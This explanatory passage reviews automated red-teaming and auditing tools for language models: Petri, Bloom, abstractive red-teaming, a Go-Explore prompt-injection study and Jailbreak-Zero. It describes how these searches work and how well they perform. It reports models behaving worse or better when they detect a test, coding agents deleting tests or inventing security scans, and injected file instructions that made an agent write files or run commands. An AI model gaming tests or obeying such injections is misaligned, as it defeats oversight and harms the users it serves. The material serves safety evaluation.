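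Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for Petri. It warns that the judge can miss subtle misalignment and flag harmless behaviour, and recommends that researchers check a sample by hand. The transcripts can also look artificial, and a target that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual. For example, auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats. In March 2026, Anthropic published work on a measure of how hard it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real use.

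Petri's reliance on people for ideas is a more serious limit on finding new failure types. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed instruction into many similar ones. Newer models may be better at inventing scenarios, but by Anthropic's October 2025 account, automation helped more with producing variants than with widening the range of scenarios.

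*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a measurement tool of the same name, designed to complement Petri. The researcher describes one behaviour, and Bloom tests for it in four stages. One agent studies the description and any examples, another invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, and a third plays them out with the target. A judge then scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of scenarios that score at least 7.

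Bloom has a setting that controls how much its scenarios vary. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten different scenarios and four altered versions of each. A team studying a single behaviour can therefore still choose between varied scenarios and close variants.

To check Bloom's accuracy, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the instructed one. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores. This shows good agreement on how to rank transcripts but doesn't measure the false-positive rate, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying its mistakes.

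Rahn, Qi and colleagues point out in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026) that a fixed set of test questions is too small to reveal rare failures, while automated attacks often find strange prompts that no real user would type. Their method, abstractive red-teaming, instead searches for categories of request that lead a model to break a given rule. One category might be all requests in Chinese about family roles.

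The method begins with a rule, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A language model trained on 1.4 million public requests proposes a category of request, and a second model writes 16 realistic requests that fit it. The model being tested answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks the rule. The search then moves towards categories with worse average scores. In one version, reinforcement learning trains the model that proposes categories. In the other, a language model looks for what the requests with the worst scores have in common, describes this as a new category, and tests parts of that description as well as random alternatives. This version settles quickly on whatever it finds early, so the researchers run 15 separate searches at once.

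With a budget of 102,400 requests, both versions found worse categories than random sampling did in every setting tested. Some were unexpected. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes, such as staging accidents for insurance fraud, when users asked for short lists of "grey market" car businesses, although the grey market is legal. Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when users asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology.

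These results are average scores, not failure rates, so a high-scoring category can contain harmless answers. When users asked GPT-4.1-Mini for prison survival tools, it sometimes recommended improvised blades and sometimes "mental resilience". Some of the reported failures are also debatable. One answer that Rahn and colleagues present as sexist suggested "Sass 101" to a user who had asked for funny names for women's courses.

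| | Petri | Bloom | Abstractive red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply | Scenarios to explore | One behaviour | One rule |
| The software varies | Conversations and simulated tools | Scenarios that might provoke the behaviour | Categories of ordinary request |
| The result | Transcripts to read | How often the behaviour appears | Categories that tend to break the rule |

Bloom and abstractive red-teaming can find new triggers for a failure that someone has named. Only Petri's judge gives a general score for anything that looks misaligned, so it has the best chance of catching a failure that nobody has named.

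### What a fixed budget buys

Ideally, a study would give equal budgets to searches for variants and for new types, then count what each found. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, come close to this with prompt injections against GPT-4o-mini. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the situations it has reached so it can return to them and try something different. The target agent could use files, email, the web and a command line, and some of the files contained hostile instructions.

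One enhanced search agent found five real attacks, all of which made the target write to a file. Three simpler agents, which ran for a minute each, found two real attacks, one that wrote to a file and one that read a secret. (Elsewhere the paper gives the total as two or three.) The researchers conclude that a single optimized agent finds more attacks of one kind, while a group finds more kinds.

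The evidence for this is weak. The agents differed in design as well as number, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using several. One of the three simpler agents found both attacks and the other two found none, so the variety did not come from combining agents. The comparison also used only one random seed, the number that determines the random choices a search makes. In another experiment, the number of suspected attacks ranged from 0 to 16 depending on the seed, and the comparison used the seed that produced 16.

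A larger experiment ran up to 100 agents for a minute each, with different seeds. The number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 agents, while the number of attacks kept rising, to 54. The search may have been exhausted, but Bhatt and colleagues detected attacks with a set of fixed checks for dangerous actions, so it could find only what those checks recognised. The plateau may therefore reflect the limits of the checks as much as the range of the target's weaknesses.

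They then repeated the experiment with a filter that blocked suspicious prompts. The agents found up to 27 attacks, all of which wrote to files. Since no type appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be zero. But in a separate, longer run with a filter, four of the six real attacks ran commands or other code on the machine. The estimate would have been badly wrong for the longer run, so we can infer little from it about any search other than the one that produced it.

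False alarms used up much of the effort, as between 70% and 90% of suspected attacks in the study were not real. At those rates, finding five real attacks means checking between 17 and 50 suspected ones, which would take roughly three to eight hours at ten minutes each. Rewarding the search agent for apparent progress made this worse. When this was the only change, the search produced 18 suspected attacks, none of them real.

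### Coverage of a fixed list

The number of distinct problems that a search finds also depends on how it measures variety. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates two measures that are easy to confuse. It starts from 14 categories of unsafe content, such as violent crime and privacy violations, taken from the policy of Llama Guard, a safety classifier. An attacking model reads one category's definition and writes thousands of prompts that might get a target model to produce such content. The method keeps a prompt only if all five of the target's sampled answers are unsafe.

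Coverage is the share of the 14 categories in which more than 10% of the prompts succeed. Diversity is the average number of topics among the successful prompts in a category. Hu and colleagues also measure fidelity, which is how closely the prompts resemble what real users type. The table shows how several versions of the attacker did against Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attacker | Categories covered | Average success rate | Topics per category | Fidelity |
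|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| No extra training, told to change topic after a success | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successful prompts | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on varied and realistic prompts | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training the attacker on successful prompts helped it succeed in more categories, but it covered slightly fewer topics in each. Removing near-duplicates from the training examples almost doubled the number of topics but lost one category. The trade-off is mild, and the attacker trained without near-duplicates beat the untrained one on every measure. A team that wants training data would probably choose more topics, while a team checking for gaps in its policy would choose more categories.

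Neither measure counts how many distinct weaknesses need fixing, since prompts on 346 topics might all exploit the same one. Coverage has a more basic limit because it measures only violations of 14 definitions. A coding agent that deletes tests or invents security scans violates none of them, so an attacker could reach full coverage without encountering either failure.

When Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on the nine categories where it already succeeded, it learned skills that also raised its success rate in categories left out of the training. But people had defined the categories in advance, so this shows a search getting better at finding known harms. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to a very different set of policies.

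The same study illustrates why a low estimate of the missing mass can go out of date. The researchers twice trained a target to refuse the attacks they had found, and each time they retrained the attacker against the new version. The attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, but the number of topics per category barely changed, going from 321 to 306.

### Cheap search and expensive judgement

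Automated search has been finding large numbers of AI failures for years. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reported tens of thousands of varied failures without anyone writing them by hand, though it did not claim to find every critical oversight. Newer tools also build the scenarios and sort the results. Anthropic's researchers used Petri to recreate in about 15 minutes an evaluation that had taken them more than an afternoon to build. OpenAI's GPT-Red also learns from its own failed attacks.

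As search gets cheaper, checking the results takes up a larger share of the budget. Suppose an automated search produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain a serious failure of a new type. The judge catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,980 others. An expert then has about 216 transcripts to read, which takes 36 hours at ten minutes each. If the search produced ten times as many transcripts, the reading would take 360 hours. Halving the judge's false alarms would cut the reading time nearly in half, so improving the judge may be worth more than speeding up the search.

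Anthropic searched its own records for cybersecurity incidents like the four described above. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four but left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth when it scanned that set in August. A later scan covered about 481 million transcripts. Simple checks picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, but the scan could succeed only because Anthropic already knew what to look for.

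Even with the transcripts, it was hard to decide what kind of failure they showed. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased, though its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The same incidents, first recorded as a configuration error, were now considered misalignment, which calls for a different repair.
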